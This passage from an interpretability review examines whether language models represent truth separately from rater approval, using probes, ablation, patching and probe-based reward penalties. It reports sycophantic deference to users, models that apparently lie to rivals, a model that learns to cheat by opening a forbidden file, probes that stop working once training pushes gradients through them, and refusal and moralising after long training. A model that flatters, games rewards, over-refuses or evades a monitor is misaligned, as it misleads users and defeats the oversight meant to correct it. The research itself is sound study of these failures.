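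A threshold can't explain the result of Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They asked three post-trained models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on subjects such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured knowledge of a question as

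*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

*K* doesn't depend on a threshold, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves it unchanged. The outside scores included the model's probability of generating an answer and its probability of calling that answer correct when asked. The inside score came from a linear probe. For the question of which company produced the Volvo B58 bus, there were two right answers and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's probability of generating an answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, its probability of calling an answer correct ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

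Across the three models, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best outside score's. The difference was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. For about 7% of questions, no correct answer appeared in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

Part of the contrast with the logic task arises because the 40% is a relative gain. In the Volvo example, a rise from 5/8 to 8/8 is an increase of 0.375 in *K* but a relative gain of 60%. In relative terms, the probe's advantage on the logic task was about 9% at 0.6B and under 1% at 8B, still far below 40%. The tasks also differ, since the logic prompts contained everything needed to reach a verdict, while Gekhman and colleagues chose facts that models had to recall and could not easily guess. Answering in their usual way, the models got only 21% right. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest from the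 1,000 generated raised this to 23.7%, a much smaller gain than the 40% might suggest.

The wording of the answers may also have helped their probe. In its training data, each right answer matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled with a setting that makes outputs more random. The correct answers added by hand to the test also used the dataset's wording. A classifier that saw only the answer text could show how much this mattered.

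Another explanation is that a better prompt may bring out some of the knowledge that seems available only to a probe. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using only models' outputs. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could complete it in its original Wikipedia context, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. For example, a model might recall that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning first.

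### Large gaps that need stronger tests

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) reports the gaps most relevant to pleasing people. Park, Pyun and Jo trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On most tests of plain knowledge, the first probe was hardly more accurate than the model. But on TruthfulQA, it was 21.3 points more accurate for Qwen 2.5 7B and 19.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about age stereotypes, the differences were 9.3 and 29.3 points.

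About half of the stereotype questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in at most 27% of cases. This is a bias against one kind of answer, like Qwen3-0.6B's bias towards YES, and making "undetermined" more probable by a fixed amount might remove part of the gap. Park, Pyun and Jo argue that the gap comes from a mismatch between two sets of directions. They found that their correction worked along directions well separated from those that set the probabilities of the answer symbols, but this doesn't rule out a constant bias against the idea of "undetermined", whichever symbol stands for it.

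Another weakness of TruthfulQA is that its right answers can often be identified without seeing the question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used only six features of the answer text to distinguish right answers from wrong ones with 68.9% accuracy on the newer version, which has two answers per question. The number of negations was the most useful feature, because the right answer often denies a misconception. For the original multiple-choice version, TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% with the question hidden. A probe trained on TruthfulQA could learn such patterns, so its advantage over the model need not come from knowledge of the facts.

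Some apparent gaps come from comparing different kinds of measurement. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient descriptions, 144 of them urgent. A probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers identified 45.1% of the urgent cases. The researchers called the difference a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but AUROC measures how well the probe ranks urgent cases above the others, while 45.1% is a detection rate at one cutoff. In the miscalibrated example above, a cutoff of 6 would leave the AUROC at 1 and reduce the detection rate to 0.

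Much of the shortfall came from reading the answers badly. The researchers had searched for keywords and missed advice such as to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raised the detection rate to 72.9%. The probe may also have detected where a description came from. One physician had written 200 of the cases, 132 of them urgent, while only 12 of the 200 real patient messages were urgent. A probe that did nothing but recognise the physician's cases would have an AUROC of

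½[1 + 132/144 − 68/256] ≈ 0.83.

### Controls for a claim of separate representations

These problems suggest five checks:

| Control | What researchers do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-text baseline | Fit a simple classifier to features such as length and negation | True and false answers differ in style |
| Candidate-only input | Give the model the answer without the question or premises | Some answers sound right or wrong by themselves |
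| Held-out structures | Test on templates or kinds of argument absent from training | The probe learned particular templates |
| Output-score baseline | Rank answers by the model's own probabilities, and fit a cutoff | The information was already in the output |
| Control task | Fit the same kind of probe to shuffled labels | The probe can fit almost anything |

Shuffling the labels is the weakest of these checks. If false answers are longer than true ones, shuffling breaks that pattern too, so a probe that measures only length will pass. This is a serious risk on HaluEval QA, a test of invented answers, where wrong answers average 11.2 words and right ones 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues' six text features had an AUROC of 0.973 on that test. Text features also outperformed a probe when Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions. For the 4B model, ten text features predicted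 correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Simple word counts also matched or beat several of the sycophancy probes.

On the logic task, a probe given only the candidate conclusion still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included, because many of the negated conclusions sounded implausible. When the false conclusions instead swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This larger gap is much better evidence that the model had checked the conclusion against the premises.

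Probes can also do little better than scores based on a model's output. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts on which groups of physics questions a model will be sensitive to shortcuts. The probe clearly outperformed a classifier based on the words in the question, but its AUROC was only 0.033 higher than that of a score based on the uncertainty of the model's output. With 135 groups, that difference could easily be due to chance. The difficulty of a question can be enough to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt, which included the question's category.

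Jayabahu adds a way to separate what is true from what the model is about to output. In one version of the secret-bit game, each prompt assigned two random letters to 0 and 1, so a probe couldn't learn the answer from a fixed output letter. This version also showed that two reward-trained models, which on average seemed to lie to rivals about half the time, were giving rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was. Researchers can detect this by calculating the rate of false answers separately for each value of the bit.

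A claim that truth and endorsement are separate needs these controls for both probes. The answer-text baseline may be especially hard for an endorsement probe to beat, because raters favor length and confidence, which are both visible in the text.

### Raters who are wrong in a pattern

The strongest evidence for the threshold explanation comes from artificial tasks in English, run on models with at most 8 billion parameters. The tasks involved no raters, so they could not test cases where the truth differs from what a rater would endorse.

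Raters' systematic mistakes would create a different problem from a bias towards YES. Suppose a feedback-trained model has learned that its raters think people on the Moon could see the Great Wall, and that they don't know bananas are berries. Its margin might be +3 for the false claim about the wall and −3 for the true one about bananas. Any cutoff low enough to accept the true claim would also accept the false one.

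A small average gap wouldn't rule this out. If a model's margin depended only on what raters would endorse, and they misjudged 0.8% of true statements and 0.8% of false ones, the margin's AUROC for truth would be 0.992. A perfect truth probe would beat it by 0.008, the same advantage Villuri and colleagues measured at 8B. Yet on the statements the raters misjudged, the margin would have an AUROC of 0 and the probe 1. Researchers therefore need to compare probes with output scores separately on those statements, using enough of them to measure the difference.

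## Whether changing the representations changes the behaviour

Even a probe that beats all these baselines may read information that the model never uses, as Jayabahu's failure to make a reward-trained model truthful by steering suggests. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a less clear-cut case in small models trained on nested brackets. A probe's estimates of the nesting depth at each position correlated with the real depth at about 0.67. Removing the depth information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, whereas blocking the models' attention to the most recent unclosed bracket did. But further tests suggested that the depth information helped direct this attention, so the models may have used it.

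### Adding, removing and copying

Adding a direction to a model's representations tests whether doing so is enough to change the answer. Removing the direction, called ablation, tests whether the model's usual answer depends on it. Both tests require choosing the direction in advance.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, record an activation from one run, and copy it into the same place in the other. If the second answer changes to match the first, the copied activation contained whatever made the difference. Marks and Tegmark used this method to find where a model stores the truth of a statement. But a patch copies everything in the activation, including any information about the coming answer, so it shows where an effect arises but not which property causes it.

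A narrower patch swaps only the value along one direction. If *w* has length 1, then

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*) *w* + (*h*ₒ · *w*) *w*,

where *h*ₒ is the activation from the other run. This keeps the value along *w* within the model's normal range, which adding a large multiple of *w* may not.

### How interventions mislead

Ablation often fails to remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model writes the same yes-or-no property *y* into two coordinates, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first. Zeroing that coordinate leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can still read *y* perfectly. The model fails if its later layers read the first coordinate and behaves as before if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the model needed *y*, because *y* was available throughout.

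Jiang found the same problem in models trained to track parity, combinations of permutations, and bracket depth. After ablation, refit probes recovered their original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then removed one probe direction after another, aiming to continue until no linear probe could beat guessing, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. On the parity task, a pretrained Mamba model lost 0.02% of its accuracy when one direction was removed and nearly all of it when the whole set was removed. So if removing a single truth direction doesn't change a model's behaviour, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a representation of truth.

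Interventions can also damage the model or change more than one property. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 9B when it was instructed to answer deceptively. They split its activations into sparse features and ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

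Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both measures changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the intervention hadn't simply broken it. The features therefore influenced the answers, but removing them mostly made the model say "False" more often. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy under the deceptive prompt had been 40% and did not improve.

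### Removing a direction for giving in

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ran a preregistered ablation test in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They asked models trivia questions, objected to the answers, and looked for a direction that separated cases where the model reversed a right answer from cases where it kept its answer. They compared different objections to the same question, so the direction couldn't merely track how hard the question was. They then removed the direction at every layer and tested the models on other questions.

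| Model | Probe, AUROC | Right answers reversed before removal (%) | Change after removal (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

Ablating the direction prevented about a quarter of the reversals in Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's strength predicts whether its direction matters, but three models are too few to establish this. The interval for the smallest model also includes a 4.8-point fall, so the direction might matter there too. The Llama result rules out an effect that large from this ablation. However, the software needed for the ablation made Llama repeat itself in 13% of conversations, whether or not the direction was ablated, compared with under 1% in ordinary use. A study that used this software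 only for the ablated model could have mistaken the repetition for an effect of the ablation.

### Where a user's opinion takes effect

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used patching to study how a user's opinion changes a model's answer. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The suggested answer was always wrong. The models chose it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. At least two of the seven, OPT and Pythia, had no feedback training, so models can defer to users this often without it. These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

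To follow the answer as it formed, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the activation at each layer. For each option *x*, they calculated

decision score = (*l*ₓ − lowest *l*) / (highest *l* − lowest *l*),

where *l* is the score the output step gives an option. If options A to D score 1, 2, 3 and 5, their decision scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the decision scores were similar with and without the user's opinion until about layer 16 of 32. By about layer 19, the model favoured the user's answer if there was an opinion and the correct answer otherwise. But with an opinion, the correct answer never built up a strong lead, so "overridden" overstates the reversal. The method detects only information already in a form that the output step can use, so the activations might still encode the correct answer along another direction.

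Wang and colleagues then patched activations between the two kinds of prompt. Copying from the prompt without an opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, while copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. This changes the representations directly, but only at layer 32, Llama's last. By then the activation contains a nearly finished answer, so replacing it would change the output regardless of what had produced that answer. Patching at layers 16 to 19 would have been a better test of where the opinion takes effect, though it would not isolate the model's belief either.

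The wording comparisons help explain why the models agreed with the user. Describing the user as a beginner or an expert changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. If the models had treated the opinion as evidence, an expert's view should have counted for more. Changing "I believe" to "They believe" lowered agreement by an average of 13.6 points even though the suggested answer was still in the prompt, so the models weren't simply copying the suggested letter.

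### Belief and retraction

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, manipulated a direction that may represent belief. They studied when a model spontaneously retracts a wrong answer it has just given. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked such follow-up questions. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B retracted at most 26% of these answers, and Olmo retracted only 1.5% on one dataset.

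The researchers trained probes to distinguish right from wrong answers on three other question sets. When applied just after the model's own answer, these probes were much better at predicting whether the model would retract the answer than whether the answer was correct. The models tended to keep wrong answers that the probes scored as true. In these cases, the model seems to have failed to use its knowledge while answering, rather than to have represented the truth and said something else.

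To test whether the direction mattered, Yang and Jia steered the activation at the last token of the answer. Pushing towards "false" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, and pushing towards "true" reduced retractions almost to zero. A simple explanation would be that steering merely affected whether the model stopped writing after its answer. To rule this out, they added the word "is" after each answer so that the model had to continue. These are the results for Llama on one dataset:

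| Intervention | Wrong answers retracted (%) | Share of retractions that were justified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 82.5 |
| Push towards "false" | 97.2 | 50.3 |
| Push towards "true" | 32.1 | 98.5 |
| Patch attention weights from the "false" run | 59.4 | 76.9 |
| Patch attention values from the "false" run | 97.8 | 50.7 |

Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, and attention values are the information it takes from those tokens. Patching the values reproduced nearly the whole effect, so steering seems to have changed what information the model took from its answer more than how much it drew on that answer.

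After the push towards "false", about half of the answers the model retracted were correct. This is expected if the direction represents belief, because the push would make the model treat every answer as false. Pushing the model this way doesn't make it more accurate, and Ying and colleagues likewise found that their general truth direction didn't improve factual answers.

Yang and Jia show more than a correlation, because changing the direction changed the models' behaviour. But truth and endorsement nearly always coincided in the probes' training data, so a direction that represents whether someone will accept an answer could have produced the same results. The experiment shows that the models use a representation of truth, of endorsement, or of a mixture of the two.

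### Putting a probe's score into training

Interventions during training can test more directly than steering which representations shaped a model's answers.

In an early version of this approach, Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a sycophancy probe on a reward model's activations and subtracted its score *S* from the reward *R*:

new reward = *R* − *λS*.

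The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an honest answer has a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of −1, while a flattering one has a reward of 2.3 and a score of +1. With *λ* = 0.5, the rewards become 2.5 and 1.8, so the honest answer now scores higher. In part of the probe's training data, an answer was labelled sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong, so that the penalty would not apply to all agreement.

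The researchers generated up to 32 responses to each request for feedback on a poem and chose the one with the highest reward. They measured how much warmer the feedback was when users said they liked the poem than when they said they disliked it. Choosing from more responses increased this difference with UltraRM's original reward and decreased it with the new reward. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, so preference data don't always favour sycophancy. The experiment didn't train the model that wrote the feedback, so it shows that a probe can change which answers a reward model prefers, but not what a model would learn from the new rewards. The feedback was also about taste, so there was no true answer to conflict with approval.

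Fel and colleagues trained OLMo models with a penalty on how much a preference depends on a sycophancy direction. The preferred answers in their data came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a small one. A judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the answers, but training on them without the penalty still made the OLMo models more sycophantic, probably because the large Qwen model was over ten times as sycophantic as the small one. Adding the penalty prevented this increase.

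This is evidence that the direction played a part in how the behaviour developed. However, only one measure of dependence worked well, which multiplies the preference's sensitivity to the direction by the activation's position along it. Two other measures, which add noise along the direction or swap in values from other examples, did not work, though they should have if ending the dependence were all that mattered. Fel and colleagues suspect that the penalty based on the first measure worked because it changed the weight updates more strongly. That leaves some doubt about whether sycophancy fell because the model stopped relying on its representation of agreement.

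### When the probe survives

Training a model on a probe's score may make the probe unreliable. The model can lower the score by giving different answers, or its activations can change so that the probe no longer responds to the same answers. If researchers use the score only in the reward, training directly encourages only different answers. If they also pass the gradient (the calculation of how to adjust each weight) through the probe, training directly changes the activations.

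Fel and colleagues compared these methods in two settings. In one, Qwen3.5-9B had to make a target number from other numbers and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary reward training raised cheating from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score nearly eliminated cheating, and the model solved 96–98% of the problems honestly. In the other, the score discouraged harmful answers.

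| Setting and measure | How the score entered training | Original probe before | Original probe after | Refit probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file, balanced accuracy | As reward only | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Forbidden file, balanced accuracy | With gradients through the probe | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, AUROC | As reward only | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | – |
| Harmful answers, AUROC | With gradients through the probe | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

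The original probe was fairly reliable when its score served only as reward. When gradients passed through it, it became much less accurate, although a new probe could still find the information. The harmfulness results come from single training runs. After longer training with gradients (400 updates), one model's original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Even when the score served only as reward, long training eventually produced repeated refusals and moralising. A probe used in this way is effectively another rater, and a model can exploit its mistakes.

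A refit linear probe can fail too. Fel and colleagues show how a model can move a property into its product with another feature. Suppose both *x* and *c* are +1 or −1, and the model records *c* and *cx*:

| Property *x* | Possible activations (*c*, *cx*) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

No straight line separates the two groups, but multiplying the coordinates gives *x*. A small network learned roughly this kind of code when the researchers found and removed the linear direction every ten steps or fewer. With 20 or more steps between removals, it rebuilt a linear code instead. The layer may also lose the information, as happened in some of their image classifiers. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to try the original probe, a refit linear probe and a nonlinear one.

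### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these studies crosses truth with the verdicts of the raters who trained the model. Programs would suit such an experiment because researchers can check whether they work, and raters can be wrong about them in predictable ways. Suppose a model judges whether short programs work, and raters score its verdicts. The raters miss certain faults and distrust certain correct programs:

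| | Raters endorse "works" | Raters endorse "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| The program works | Ordinary correct programs | Programs that call themselves, or use one-letter variable names |
| The program is faulty | Programs that fail only on empty input or very large numbers | Programs that fail on ordinary input |

Researchers would start with a model that can judge all these programs correctly, then train it on the raters' scores. They would fit truth and endorsement directions using equal numbers of programs from each of the four cells. Including the conflict cases can change the truth direction considerably. In Jayabahu's game, truth directions fitted with and without them had cosine similarities of only 0.53–0.59 at the last layer.

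The fitting data would include only some of the raters' mistakes, such as those about empty input and programs that call themselves. The test would use mistakes about large numbers and one-letter names. If both used the same kinds of mistakes, an "endorsement" direction might just detect empty-input faults.

The researchers would then remove the endorsement directions, refit the probe, and repeat until endorsement was no longer decodable, while checking that truth still was. They would do the same for truth in a separate run. They would also try the narrower patch, replacing a program's endorsement value with one from a program that raters judge the opposite way. In the ideal case, these would be the results on programs that raters misjudge:

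| Intervention | Approval-predicting model, correct verdicts (%) | Truth-tracking model, correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Remove endorsement | 50, or more if it falls back on truth | 100 |
| Remove truth | 0 | 50 |
| Swap in the opposite endorsement value | 100 | 100 |
| Swap in the opposite truth value | 0 | 0 |
| Remove equally many random directions | 0 | 100 |

If removing a model's representation of endorsement raised its accuracy from near 0 to near 100%, the model must have already represented the truth while answering as its raters would. This would be the strongest evidence that a gap between its representations of truth and endorsement drives trained behaviour. A rise to only 50% would show that the model depended on endorsement, but not that it could also use the truth.

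Real effects would probably be smaller, and several results would be ambiguous:

| Result | Possible explanations | Way to distinguish them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither removal changes the verdicts | The model uses a nonlinear code, or learned habits without estimating approval | Use nonlinear probes, and patch whole activations at several layers |
| Both removals make verdicts less accurate | The model is damaged, or uses both properties | Test unrelated skills, and repeat the removals at later layers |
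| Removing endorsement gives 50% accuracy | The model is guessing, or now says "works" every time | Score working and faulty programs separately |
| Only the mistakes used for fitting respond | The direction tracks one kind of program, or the model has no general estimate of approval | Fit on more kinds of mistake and test on others |

To test whether the ratings created the dependence on endorsement, researchers could repeat the removals on the model before feedback training and on a copy trained on error-free ratings. They could also train a copy on the original ratings while penalising dependence on the endorsement direction, as Fel and colleagues did for sycophancy. They would need to refit the direction as training changed it. If this copy learned from the raters' correct scores but not from their mistakes, and penalising a random direction did not have the same effect, the endorsement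 direction would be part of how the ratings taught the model to give wrong answers.
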